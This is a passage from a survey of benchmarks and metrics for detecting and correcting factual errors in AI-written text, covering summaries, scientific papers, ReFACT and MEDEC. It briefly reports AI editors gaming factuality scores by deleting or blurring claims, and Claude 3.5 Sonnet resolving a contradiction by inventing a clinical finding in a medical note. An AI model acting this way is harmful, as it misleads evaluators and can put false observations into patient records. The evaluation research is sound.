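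Of the summaries, 1,250 were of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and averaged three sentences. Coreference errors and entity errors were the two most frequent types in these. The other 1,000 came from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries. Pagnoni and colleagues report no link errors in them because, they argue, a single sentence has nothing to link to. That reasoning is a little too strict, since their own example of a link error, scientists doing things in the wrong order, fits in one sentence. Later papers also give results for link errors on XSum, so the annotations evidently contain some. Still, a single-sentence summary clearly has few opportunities for this kind of error.

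A basic neural summariser made factual errors in 74% of its CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, while BERTSum and BART, which had first learned from large amounts of general text, made them in 23% and 27%. Most of the improvement came from fewer errors inside a statement, such as wrong names and verbs, so link errors made up a larger share of those that remained. These systems are now old, and *FRSUM* (2022), which used the same error types to examine later summaries, reports that coreference and link errors seldom appear in them. How common link errors are therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the kind of summary.

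Training on swapped words doesn't seem to help a model detect link errors. FactCC is an automatic checker trained on artificial errors, and its scores were almost unrelated to human judgments of link errors. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that artificial errors have to go beyond simple pronoun swaps. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) tested three checkers on FRANK and found that they generally did worst on link errors. In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022), an editor called FactEdit was tested on summaries that contained link errors, and it raised the share that an automatic checker judged factual by about five percentage points.

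Contradictions within a document show even more clearly that an error can be hard to notice even when the edit needed to fix it is small. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) uses ContraDoc, a dataset in which one sentence of a document contradicts something elsewhere in it, as with "Zully donated her kidney" and "Zully never donated her kidney". Removing "never" would correct the document only if Zully did donate her kidney. GPT-4o correctly judged whether a document contained a contradiction about 74% of the time, and the smaller Llama 3.2 about 64%, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. According to *LegalWiz* (2025), trained annotators also missed many of ContraDoc's contradictions.

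These results don't mean that most errors require comparing distant passages. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, most of the errors planted in newspaper articles required world knowledge to notice, and models did best on errors that the surrounding text exposed. A nearby clue seems to make an error easier to find, while ContraDoc shows that a model can miss a clue in a long document.

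### Errors that later sentences depend on

If many errors are local, a corrector can work through a text one sentence at a time. This takes less computation than rewriting the whole text and limits the damage a bad edit can do. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method of this kind. For each sentence, a model writes a second sentence with the same scope. Another model checks whether the two contradict each other and, if they do, revises the original to remove the conflicting information. Sentences with no detected contradiction stay unchanged. The researchers repeat the process about three times.

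Correcting each sentence separately can fail when later sentences depend on the error. If a model writes that the Forth Bridge carries a road, it may go on to describe the lanes and the traffic. Changing "road" to "railway" would leave those descriptions in place, and a corrector that reads each sentence alone might not detect the error in them.

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested what happens when the first error in an answer changes. They asked three models 200 obscure factual questions. Of the 600 answers, 128 stated a wrong fact and then made at least one claim that built on it. Removing answers that hedged or refused left 111, of which 72 came from the smallest model, ALLaM-2-7B.

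Researchers cut each answer at the first wrong fact, inserted the right one and had the model continue from there. Annotators who didn't know which version they were reading counted the false or unsupported claims after that point. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The new continuations were about as long as the old ones, so the models hadn't avoided errors simply by writing less.

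Two further tests count against reading this as evidence that one early mistake causes the others and that correcting it lets the model state later facts correctly. Sadi and colleagues found that inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well as inserting the right one. Among the 97 answers where the model continued in both cases, 45.4% had a later error after the right fact and 39.2% after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models also rarely gave the right answer when asked each question again on its own, doing so in only 2 of 111 cases.

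Sadi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Any substitution may interrupt a series of claims that built on the original error, or some of the later errors may be separate fabrications that happen to be less common after a new opening. The researchers' selection of answers makes the second explanation more plausible. They kept only answers in which a wrong fact had led to further claims, so a new continuation would probably have contained fewer errors on average, whatever came before it. Keeping the original wrong fact and sampling several new continuations could test this.

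Although the models in this experiment rewrote everything after the repair, nearly half of the answers still contained a later error. A post-editing model that changes only the first wrong fact leaves the other claims unchanged, including those that depended on that fact. Even when the first edit is one word long, a full correction may require changes to several sentences.

### Errors that undermine a paper's argument

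Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) designed the errors in *FLAWS* to be document-level. They took machine-learning papers accepted at a major 2025 conference, had a model list each paper's main claims, then had it insert an error that would undermine one of them. The model could change several passages to keep the error consistent, and it also listed unedited passages that the error affected. For example, changing the description of an algorithm's objective might make a later statement about the algorithm's complexity wrong.

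The benchmark has 713 test items, each a paper with one planted error. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted 448 of the errors and GPT-5 planted 265. Some papers appear twice, once with an error from each model. The tested models received the full paper as a PDF and could return up to ten passages in order of importance. A model succeeded if at least one passage matched any part of the error.

GPT-5 did best of the five models, finding 9.0% of the errors with its first guess, 19.2% within three guesses and 39.1% within ten. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found 35.2% within ten, and the other three models found between 19.8% and 23.4%. The models did not have to repair the errors. Fully correcting an error would require changing every affected passage back.

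These are 2025 models, and their low scores are partly due to how Xi and colleagues chose the errors. After a model planted an error, they had a fresh copy of the same model judge whether the error was too easy and then try to find it. They discarded errors that the copy judged too easy or found, which left only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. The 39.1% is therefore a score on errors that one model had already missed.

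Locality may not explain all of the difference between this figure and a score on one-word swaps, because FLAWS also uses longer texts, harder subjects and filtered errors. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to keep the error the same and change how much of the text the model is given.

### Giving the model less of the text

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 scientific papers with 91 real errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Given the full papers, the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. For 36 of the errors, the researchers then gave each model only the page containing the error, with the same instructions.

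| Model | Change in share of errors found, in percentage points | Change in share of flags that were right, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.5 | +4.7 |
| o3 | +8.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The two strongest models found more errors when they had less to read, so for these errors the rest of the paper was mainly a distraction. The results for the three weaker models show little, because with only 36 errors, a gain of two percentage points is less than one error per run.

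Part of the larger gains may also come from having less text to search. Every page the models received contained an error, so a model that flagged something on each page was more likely to be right than one that had to search a whole paper. Testing the models on pages without errors would have shown whether they were reading more accurately or just had fewer places to look.

The choice of errors matters even more. Son and colleagues left out any error that spanned several sections. They also left out all errors in equations and proofs, because a mathematical argument often relies on definitions from earlier sections. The benchmark has 91 errors, 37 of them in equations and proofs. If they left out errors for no other reason, about 18 of the other 54 spanned several sections, so 55 of the 91 (60%) were unsuitable for a one-page test. The proportion may be much lower in ordinary text, because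 scientific papers are more tightly argued than most articles and these errors were serious enough to need a published correction or retraction. The test shows that extra text can hurt when one page is enough, but not how often one page is enough.

An error's position in the document may also affect whether a model detects it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) divided financial documents into three parts and found that models detected errors best in the last part, less well in the first and worst in the middle. A model might therefore spot a wrong figure in an isolated sentence but miss the same figure halfway through a report.

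A more decisive test would give a model the same error in its sentence alone, in its paragraph and in the whole article. None of the benchmarks above includes all three lengths. The isolated sentence would need names in place of pronouns, or a model could fail on "It carries the road" because it doesn't know which bridge "it" is. Each length would also need error-free versions as controls, since a longer text gives a model more chances to flag a correct statement. Repeating the test with a reference document would show whether a model failed for lack of context or lack of evidence.

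Researchers would have to compare the results error by error. If a model found ten errors only with the full article but missed ten others that it had caught in the isolated sentence, its average score would stay the same. The errors would also have to be ones that models made themselves. When errors are planted, the benchmark's builder affects how much reading further helps by deciding whether to keep a later sentence that reveals the error.

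## How corrections are scored

A benchmark has to score both repair and preservation, because a model can easily achieve either without the other.

To compare the measures on concrete answers, suppose four models received the corrupted bridge passage, in which "road" replaces "railway" and "Aberdeen" replaces "Edinburgh".

- Answer A restores both words and changes nothing else.
- Answer B restores both words and also turns "was designed by" into "is the work of".
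- Answer C is the corrupted passage, unchanged.
- Answer D restores "Edinburgh", leaves "road" and changes the correct year, 1890, to 1889.

A is perfect, and B is accurate but makes a needless change. C and D each contain two errors, though D is arguably worse because the model introduced one of its errors.

### Whether the errors are gone

The simplest check is an exact match with the original word. For the missing terms in *ReFACT*, Wang and colleagues ignore only differences in spacing. They rejected BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, because it scored answers that reversed the facts above 0.85. At the two positions with planted errors in the bridge passage, A and B get both words right, D gets one and C gets neither. D's wrong year does not affect this score, because the builder planted no error there.

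For localisation, the model marks a stretch of text, and the scorer compares it with the true error using *intersection over union*:

> intersection over union = characters in both stretches / characters in either stretch

Wang and colleagues accept a mark that scores at least 0.5. If the error is "Aberdeen" (8 characters), a model that marked "west of Aberdeen" (16 characters) would score 8/16 and just pass. A model that marked "Firth of Forth, west of Aberdeen" would score 8/32 and fail, although a reader could find the error quickly from either mark. A looser threshold would have changed little in *ReFACT*, where 90.6% of the wrong marks analysed shared no characters with the true error.

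Long answers written by models have no planted errors, so researchers usually score the share of atomic claims that are supported, as *FActScore* (2023) does. The bridge passage makes about six such claims: the opening date, the railway, the firth, the position relative to Edinburgh and the two designers. All six are true in A and B. C and D each have four true claims, so this score can't distinguish an error the model missed from one it added.

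Gao and colleagues, who built the web-searching editor RARR, count whole sentences. Their *attribution* score is the share of sentences in the corrected text that the retrieved evidence fully supports, according to human judges. They also define an automatic version for a corrected text *y* and a set of evidence *A*:

> attribution(*y*, *A*) = average over sentences *s* in *y* of [ highest NLI(*e*, *s*) over snippets *e* in *A* ]

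NLI(*e*, *s*) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that snippet *e* implies sentence *s*. Human judges fail a sentence for a single wrong word. The corrupted bridge passage would score 1/2 because its first sentence is true, and correcting only "Aberdeen" would leave the score unchanged. D would score 0 because the wrong year makes the first sentence false as well.

A language model can also act as the judge. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether an editor that changes one fact in a scientific manuscript also updates every sentence that depends on it. If a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, for example, the description "medium-scale" has to change too. A program first checks each sentence for the new value or a listed synonym. If it finds neither, a Claude model decides whether the sentence expresses the new fact in other words. Among the hardest sentences, the program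 rejected 431 revisions, but 295 (68.4%) were paraphrases that a careful reader would accept. In a small pilot, the judge's agreement with a human rater on such sentences was 0.871, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Other judges have done much worse. In *ReFACT*, GPT-4o picked the correct answer from a pair only 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. *SciFix* (2023), which corrects scientific claims, found that a GPT-based judge consistently overrated corrections by GPT models and underrated all the others. Kruthof's judge probably did better partly because it was given the new fact and only had to recognise it, while GPT-4o had to rely on what it had learned about the science in training. A benchmark with planted errors can make the judge's task easier by showing it the original version.

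### How much of the text changed

Edit distance is the usual measure of preservation. Gao and colleagues calculate it in characters, where *x* is the text before editing, *y* is the text after editing and Lev is the edit distance between them:

> edit preservation(*x*, *y*) = max(1 − Lev(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), 0)

The corrupted bridge passage has 157 characters, including spaces. Answer A makes 14 character edits and scores 0.91. C makes none and scores 1. D scores 0.93, slightly more than A, the perfect answer, because turning 1890 into 1889 takes two edits and turning "road" into "railway" takes five. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of people writing with language models, raises the same objection, that character distance counts every substitution equally, whether it changes a fact or a trivial detail.

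Gao and colleagues therefore add a human judgment. *Intent preservation* is 1 if the revision completely keeps the intent of the text and 0 otherwise. They multiply it by edit preservation, then combine the result with attribution using a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

> combined preservation = intent preservation × edit preservation
>
> F1 = 2 × attribution × combined preservation / (attribution + combined preservation)

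The RARR paper compares RARR with Thorne and Vlachos's corrector, EFEC, and with LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that looks up evidence and revises its answer. The figures below are for answers that Google's PaLM model wrote to factual questions. The last row is calculated from the formula, using RARR's evidence, and is not an experimental result.

| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Combined preservation | F1 |
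|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| No editing | 35.4 | 35.4 | 100 | 52.3 |

EFEC achieved the highest attribution but kept the intent of only 16% of the answers, which the combined score rightly penalises heavily. But an editor that did nothing would score more than twice as high as LaMDA and less than five points below RARR. The gap between RARR and no editing was wider on LaMDA's dialogue answers, where only 13.2% of the content had support at the start. There, doing nothing would score 23.3, while RARR scored 41.5. An F1 of 57 therefore means little unless the score for no editing is also reported. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) includes such a baseline and calls it a trivial lower bound on edit distance.

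This kind of preservation score also penalises necessary edits. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the answers by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, their edits scored 88% for preservation. They acknowledge that the measure would heavily penalise the large changes that a badly flawed text may need.

If the benchmark has the original, it can subtract the necessary changes. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, use such a measure for repairs to computer code, where they apply it only to repairs that work. In the terms used here, it is:

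> excess edit distance = *d*(corrupted, corrected) − *d*(corrupted, original)

Each *d* is an edit distance in words (or in units of code), divided by the length of the longer text. Restoring the bridge passage takes two replacements in 29 words, so *d*(corrupted, original) is 2/29, or 0.069. Answer A makes exactly those changes, so its excess is 0. B makes three more replacements and one insertion, which lengthens the passage to 30 words, so its excess is 6/30 − 2/29 = 0.131. C makes none of the necessary changes, so its excess is −0.069. D also changes two of the 29 words, so its excess is 0, like A's.

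### Scoring each edit separately

To distinguish A from D, the scorer has to check which words changed. Grammar researchers do this by splitting a correction into separate edits, each a word or phrase with its replacement. In the general method, described in *gec-metrics* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025), a program lists the edits that turn the faulty text into the model's version and the edits that turn it into the reference, then counts those that appear in both lists.

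> edit precision = matching edits / edits the model made
>
> edit recall = matching edits / edits in the reference

In their example, "He go to the school" should become "He goes to school", which takes two edits. A model that writes "He goes to the school" has made one edit, and it is correct, so precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. A single score can combine the two:

> F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

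Grammar benchmarks usually set β to 0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. Kai and colleagues set it to 1 in their benchmark of Chinese professional writing because they consider finding errors and avoiding false corrections equally important. Answer B, with precision 2/3 and recall 1, would score 0.80 with β at 1 and 0.71 with β at 0.5.

| Answer | Word edits needed to reach the original | True claims | Distance from the corrupted text | Excess distance | Edit precision | Edit recall |
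|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2/29 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 6 of 6 | 6/30 | 0.131 | 2/3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 4 of 6 | 0 | −0.069 | Undefined | 0 |
| D | 2 | 4 of 6 | 2/29 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Similarity to the original is the most misleading column because it ranks C, which fixed nothing, above B, which fixed everything. C matches 27 of the original's 29 words, or 93%. With the same two errors left uncorrected, a longer text would score even higher, reaching 99.3% at 290 words.

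Edit size has a different weakness, since it can't show which words changed. Real systems produce the same tie as A and D. Kai and colleagues count the edits each system makes per 100 characters, and their texts with mixed grammatical and factual errors need 0.72. The small model Qwen3-4B made 0.72 when it searched for evidence after correcting the grammar, and so did the larger GLM-4.7 when it corrected everything together. But Qwen3-4B's precision was 40% and its recall 43%, while GLM-4.7's were 72% and 66%.

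Clean controls, which contain no errors, need their own score because recall is undefined for them and a single edit, however small, makes precision 0. Kai and colleagues therefore report edits per 100 characters for these texts too, where the correct value is 0. Thorne and Vlachos's test data has 1,593 correct claims and 2,289 false ones, and *Converge to the Truth* (2022) uses the correct claims to test whether a model leaves them unchanged.

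Benchmark designers also have to decide whether rewording a correct text counts as damage. *FactCorrector* compares corrected versions of true answers with the originals by several measures of word overlap and similarity, and also has a DeepSeek model judge whether the two are equivalent. Replacing "was designed by" with "is the work of" would probably pass the model's check but would lower the word-overlap scores. Together, the two methods can distinguish changes of style from changes of fact.

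Scores on clean controls are informative only alongside recall on corrupted texts, because C would get a perfect score on any clean control. Kruthof checks for such loopholes with dummy editors before testing any real editor. One returns the text unchanged, one returns an empty document, one returns only the beginning, and some add hedging phrases without correcting anything. A good scoring method should give none of them credit for updates they didn't make.

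### Valid corrections that differ from the original

Like exact match, edit precision and recall penalise valid corrections that differ from the reference answer. "It carries trains" corrects the error but would lower both scores. Kai and colleagues acknowledge that their use of a single reference answer causes this problem.

In grammatical error correction, scoring against a reference penalizes many valid corrections. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,730 corrections in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o differed from the reference. Two language models compared each pair, and people decided the cases on which the models disagreed. The judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 35.6% of cases, preferred the reference in 26.2%, and considered the two equally good in 38.2%. The share of valid alternatives should be much lower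 for corrections of wrong names and dates, with word-level errors somewhere in between.

Measuring a correction's similarity to a reference, instead of exact agreement, still doesn't show whether the correction is right. For *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) planted medical errors in clinical notes and had two doctors find and correct them. The doctors identified the faulty sentence with similar accuracy (65.9% and 66.8%), but their corrections scored 0.45 and 0.71 on an average of three similarity measures. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.70. The first doctor may have proposed worse treatments or worded the right ones differently from the reference, and the score can't distinguish between the two. It also covers only the notes for which both the reference and the system give a correction, so it doesn't penalize a system for skipping hard cases.

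SARI, the word-based score that He and colleagues used, has a mixed record. Thorne and Vlachos calculate it as:

> SARI = (F1 of words added + F1 of words kept + precision of words deleted) / 3

SARI can also compare short word sequences instead of single words. Thorne and Vlachos found that SARI correlated strongly with human scores, but *SciFix* found that it was a poor guide to whether a correction was right. *SciFix* gives an example of a wrong sentence that scores very well because it closely resembles the reference. These findings can both be true if SARI separates good systems from bad ones on average but often misjudges individual answers, or if it works only for some kinds of system.

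Goto and colleagues found evidence of the second problem in grammar correction. Scores based on matching edits had a correlation of 0.54 with human rankings for one group of systems. When the comparison also included corrections that rewrote sentences for fluency, the correlation fell to −0.59, so the scores tended to rank systems in the reverse of the human order. Using a language model as the judge did not reliably fix this. A judge based on GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.85 with human rankings for the first group, but −0.07 on an older dataset.

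Running tests is a better way to recognise an unusual repair in code. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) inserts the model's fix for one bug into an otherwise correct program and runs the tests. If they pass, the fix counts, even if it differs from the reference. The benchmark also allows a few extra changed lines before it lowers the precision score. Text has no tests to run, so the closest equivalent is to accept exact matches automatically and have a judge compare the remaining edits with the original, as Kruthof does with the new facts.

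### Deleting a claim or making it vague

A model can raise the share of supported claims by deleting text, without correcting anything. If it cut the bridge passage down to "The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890", every remaining claim would be true. *FActScore* acknowledges that it doesn't penalise a model for giving fewer facts. EFEC often shortened texts this way. One PaLM answer named the head of an Indian pay commission, said the commission began work in 2014 and wrongly dated its report to 2016. EFEC returned only the statement that the commission "was created in 2014", which received full marks for attribution and none for preservation. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and kept the rest.

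*Core* (2024) found that adding uninformative or repetitive claims could raise the factual precision of a corrupted biography above that of a clean one. If C added "The Forth Bridge is a bridge. It is in Scotland", its share of true claims would rise from four in six to six in eight. *Core* adjusts the score to count only informative claims that don't repeat each other.

Vague wording is harder to catch. "It carries traffic across the Firth of Forth" is true and keeps nearly all of the passage, but the reader no longer learns that the bridge carries a railway. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that rewrites medical answers until an automatic verifier no longer refutes any claim. In an audit of 59 real hallucinations, the system corrected 38, only narrowed the claim in 8, and caused new harm in 4. It also weakened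 11 claims that were medically defensible but had no support in the guidelines it used. Counting only refuted claims would score many of these outcomes as successes.

Deletion is sometimes the right repair, as with Messi's "airplane kick". But edit recall gives no credit for deleting "west of Aberdeen" or for writing "traffic", though both remove the false statement. Model-written errors have no original to compare against, so the scorer has to count separately the false claims the model corrected, the false claims it removed, and the true claims it kept.

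### Whether the scores match readers' preferences

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scores with readers' choices. Annotators checked 94 ChatGPT answers claim by claim, found factual errors in 61 and wrote corrected versions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then revised the same 61 answers, once with the user's question and once without it. The models received a list of true claims, so they only had to work the corrections into the text.

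Six raters compared the four revisions without knowing which model had produced them. Their instructions put factual accuracy first, then matching the style of the uncorrected answer, then natural wording. They could choose more than one revision if several were identical, and made 66 choices in all.

| Reviser | Edit distance from the uncorrected answer | BERTScore against the human correction | Times preferred |
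|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, without the question | 0.207 | 0.953 | 10 |
| GPT-4, without the question | 0.275 | 0.954 | 28 |
| ChatGPT, with the question | 0.222 | 0.956 | 13 |
| GPT-4, with the question | 0.286 | 0.953 | 15 |

In *Factcheck-Bench*, ChatGPT made smaller edits than GPT-4, but raters preferred GPT-4's revisions by 43 to 23. The paper concludes that edit distance and similarity are poor ways to evaluate revised answers.

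BERTScore also barely distinguished revised answers from uncorrected ones, which scored 0.955 against the human corrections despite their errors. A second similarity measure, based on SimCSE, rose from 0.912 before revision to between 0.931 and 0.941 after it. But among the revised answers, those from GPT-4 without the question scored lowest on this measure, even though they were the raters' clear favourite.

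The case against edit distance is weaker. The raters judged accuracy first, which edit distance doesn't measure, and they made only 66 choices. The human corrections also had an average edit distance of 0.354 from the uncorrected answers, more than any of the models' revisions. If both averages use the same scale, all four revisers had a negative excess distance, from −0.147 to −0.068, and may have changed too little. Ranking them by the smallest edit would then favor the one that fell furthest short of the human amount of editing. GPT-4 came closer to that amount in both set-ups. Its revisions with the question came closest of all, but the raters chose them only 15 times, so the amount of editing doesn't explain the raters' preferences either.

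## Correcting a text with no source to check against

In the simplest version of the task, a model receives only the corrupted text, with no source document or web search. It must rely on what it learned in training and on clues in the text.

A model can therefore miss an error such as "road" in the bridge passage either because it lacks the relevant fact or because it has the fact but fails to detect that the text contradicts it. In the first case it needs evidence, while in the second it might do better with a clearer prompt, a shorter passage or a second pass over the text.

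ReFACT, MEDEC and CLFEC all test models with no source to check against, each on a different kind of writing. Revise's *Which LLM is the best proofreader?* (2026) adds ErrataBench, a test of general proofreading. Revise sells an AI document editor, so it has a commercial interest in the results, but it has published its code and data.

| Benchmark | Texts | Planted errors | What the model returns |
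|---|---|---|---|
| ReFACT | 1,001 answers from a science forum | A negated statement or a swapped term | A verdict, a marked passage or a replacement term, in separate tests |
| MEDEC | 3,848 exam cases and hospital notes | At most one wrong diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step or microbe | "CORRECT", or the number of the faulty sentence and a new version of it |
| CLFEC | Chinese paragraphs on current affairs, finance, law and medicine | Word, grammar, punctuation and factual errors | A list of faulty passages, each with its correction |
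| ErrataBench | About 99,000 words of English, including novels, legal texts and scientific writing | Errors of spelling, word choice, grammar, punctuation and style | Editing commands, mostly find-and-replace |

### Building ReFACT

Wang and colleagues took their texts from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum for scientific questions. They selected questions with a vote score of at least 4, paired each with its highest-scoring answer, and kept only pairs with a combined length of 500 to 1,000 characters. This left 10,282 pairs.

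Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model, then corrupted the answers in several steps. It first picked out the sentences that state facts. To make a negation, it wrote a version of the answer for each factual sentence, with that sentence reversed, and chose the most convincing version. To make a swap, it chose a technical term that was not in the question and that a lay reader would find hard to judge. It then found the other mentions of the same thing and proposed false replacements for all of them, so that no later mention would expose the change. A separate classifier discarded replacements that meant the same as the original.

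Three annotators compared each corrupted answer with the original. A corrupted answer stayed in the set only if at least two of them found it coherent, relevant, false and correctly tagged. In a batch of 400, 58% passed. The finished set has 527 negations and 474 swaps. Any two annotators agreed about 73% of the time, which is modest for people who could see both versions, so some doubtful items probably remain.

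Some swaps may also be easier to spot than Wang and colleagues intended. In the examples in Gemma's instructions, "mirror neurons" became "echo neurons" and "driplines" became "stabilitylines". Neither replacement is an established scientific term, so a model could reject it as unfamiliar without knowing the correct term.

### ReFACT's results

ReFACT's three tests are separate, so a model that judged a flawed answer to be sound is still asked to locate the error. The correction test covers only swapped terms because, in preliminary trials, models undid marked negations almost every time, which left little to measure.

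| Model | Answers judged correctly | Negated sentences located | Swapped terms located | Marked terms restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 66% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 59% | 7% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71% | 61% | 46% | 24% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58% | 36% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 69% | 13% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

These figures come from Wang and colleagues' results table. The paper's prose gives higher scores for restoring terms, 44% for Gemma-3-27B and 23% for Llama-3.3-70B, and also disagrees with the table on the two smallest models. The table is safer to rely on because the paper's overall averages for both larger models match the table's figures, not those in the prose.

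Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o both scored about 67% on judgement, but they flagged answers at very different rates. Llama-3.3-70B flagged 90% of the corrupted answers, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the sound ones. GPT-4o flagged 66% of the corrupted answers and, by the same calculation, about 33% of the sound ones. Because Llama-3.3-70B also flagged so many sound answers, its high detection rate is weak evidence that it identified the planted errors.

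The gap between negations and swaps in the localisation test is partly due to different odds of guessing correctly. For a negation, the model has to name the right sentence, and a short answer has only a handful of sentences. For a swap, it has to mark the exact term, including any repetitions, so a random guess would almost never succeed.

Wang and colleagues sorted 5,826 cases in which a model marked the wrong term as the error, and found that 61% of the marked terms had no connection in meaning to the real error. They conclude that prominent terms distract the models, which mark a word like "RNA" because it looks scientific. However, technical terms made up only 12.5% of the wrong marks and names 8.8%, while general phrases made up 35.1%. A simpler explanation is that the test presupposes an error, so a model must mark something even if it detects nothing wrong.

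Wang and colleagues also argue that larger models have the same problem, but in their own breakdown, the share of unrelated marks among the Gemma models fell from 67% for the smallest to 52% for the largest.

More elaborate prompts didn't help. Gemma-3-27B scored 0.71 on judgement with a plain instruction, about the same with worked examples, and 0.64 when it also had to reason step by step. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack the necessary scientific knowledge and can't make up for that by reasoning.

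That conclusion may not hold for current models, because none of the models tested were trained for long reasoning, as is now standard. No later model seems to have a published ReFACT score, so the results cover only models that few people would now choose for the task.

### Correct answers that exact match rejects

GPT-4o probably knew the answer more often than its 28% score suggests, because exact match counts "DNA" as wrong when the original phrase is "your DNA".

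Synonyms cause the same problem. In one MEDEC case, a boy has repeated bacterial infections and no detectable antibodies, and the reference diagnosis is "Bruton agammaglobulinemia". Four OpenAI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of the two doctors wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia". Ben Abacha and colleagues point out that this is another name for the same disease, but exact match would have marked all six answers wrong.

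Science has many such pairs, so the effect on ReFACT could be large, but nobody has published a recount. A recount would be easy, because a judge would need to read only the answers that don't match. Until someone does one, ReFACT's ranking of models deserves more trust than its scores, because a model that restores 28% of the terms has very likely learned more science than one that restores 2%, whatever the true figures are.

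### MEDEC: errors in clinical notes

Most of MEDEC's texts (3,360) come from medical board exam questions. Annotators wrote one of the wrong answers into the patient description as if it were the doctor's conclusion. The other 488 texts are real notes from three hospital systems at the University of Washington. Four medical students added errors to half of these notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A model with enough medical knowledge can therefore find the error by checking the parts of the note against each other.

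One case describes a 23-year-old man who collapses while pitching in a baseball game. The corrupted note gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve that normally causes a murmur, but also records that the doctor heard no murmur. GPT-4 and o1-preview restored the correct diagnosis of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also detected the conflict but resolved it by adding a murmur to the patient's findings, which would have put a false observation into a medical record.

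Of the test notes, 51.3% contain an error, so a model could score 51.3% on detection by flagging every note. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.2% and o1-preview 67.5%, but their results on individual error types differed considerably.

| Model | Notes with an error that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 452 of 475 (95%) | 278 of 450 (62%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 297 of 475 (63%) | 98 of 450 (22%) |

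When a note contained an error, o1-preview identified the incorrect sentence 83% of the time. It rarely failed to flag a note that had an error, but it also flagged most of the correct notes.

It also did better on the exam cases (73%) than on the hospital notes (58%). Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the public exam texts in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the private hospital notes (75%) than on the exam cases (68%).

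Newer models did no better with the same prompt. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) reports detection scores of 67.4% for Grok 4, 66.9% for GPT-5, 65.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Myles and colleagues then had GPT-5 improve the prompt. It read examples of its own failures, rewrote the instructions and tried again, and the researchers kept the version that worked best. GPT-5's score rose to 78.5%, between those of the two doctors, who scored 79.6% and 71.6% on a sample of the notes. The new prompt included instructions to be conservative and not to replace one acceptable treatment with another. The researchers broke down the errors of two models, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B. With their new prompts, both raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more real errors.

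The prompt also contained a few medical facts, such as the usual cause of a certain heart infection, so the gain isn't entirely due to caution. But Myles and colleagues tuned the prompt only on exam cases, and it raised GPT-5's score on the hospital notes even more, from 57.6% to 72.9%. A few facts chosen for the exam cases are unlikely to explain the larger gain. GPT-5 evidently had much of the medical knowledge it needed but had been flagging errors too readily.

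Those results cover only detection. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the full task with several copies of one model. Two copies independently judge whether the note contains an error. If they disagree, a third decides after reading their reasoning and stated confidence. The same procedure picks the faulty sentence, and a final copy corrects it. With Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, detection rose from 69.6% to 77.0%, and the score for picking the faulty sentence rose from 31.8% to 71.6%.

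The system adds no medical knowledge, so the model must have had more than it showed on its own. However, part of the second gain may come from the system matching the sentence that a copy quotes to the most similar sentence in the note, which allows slightly misquoted answers to count as correct.

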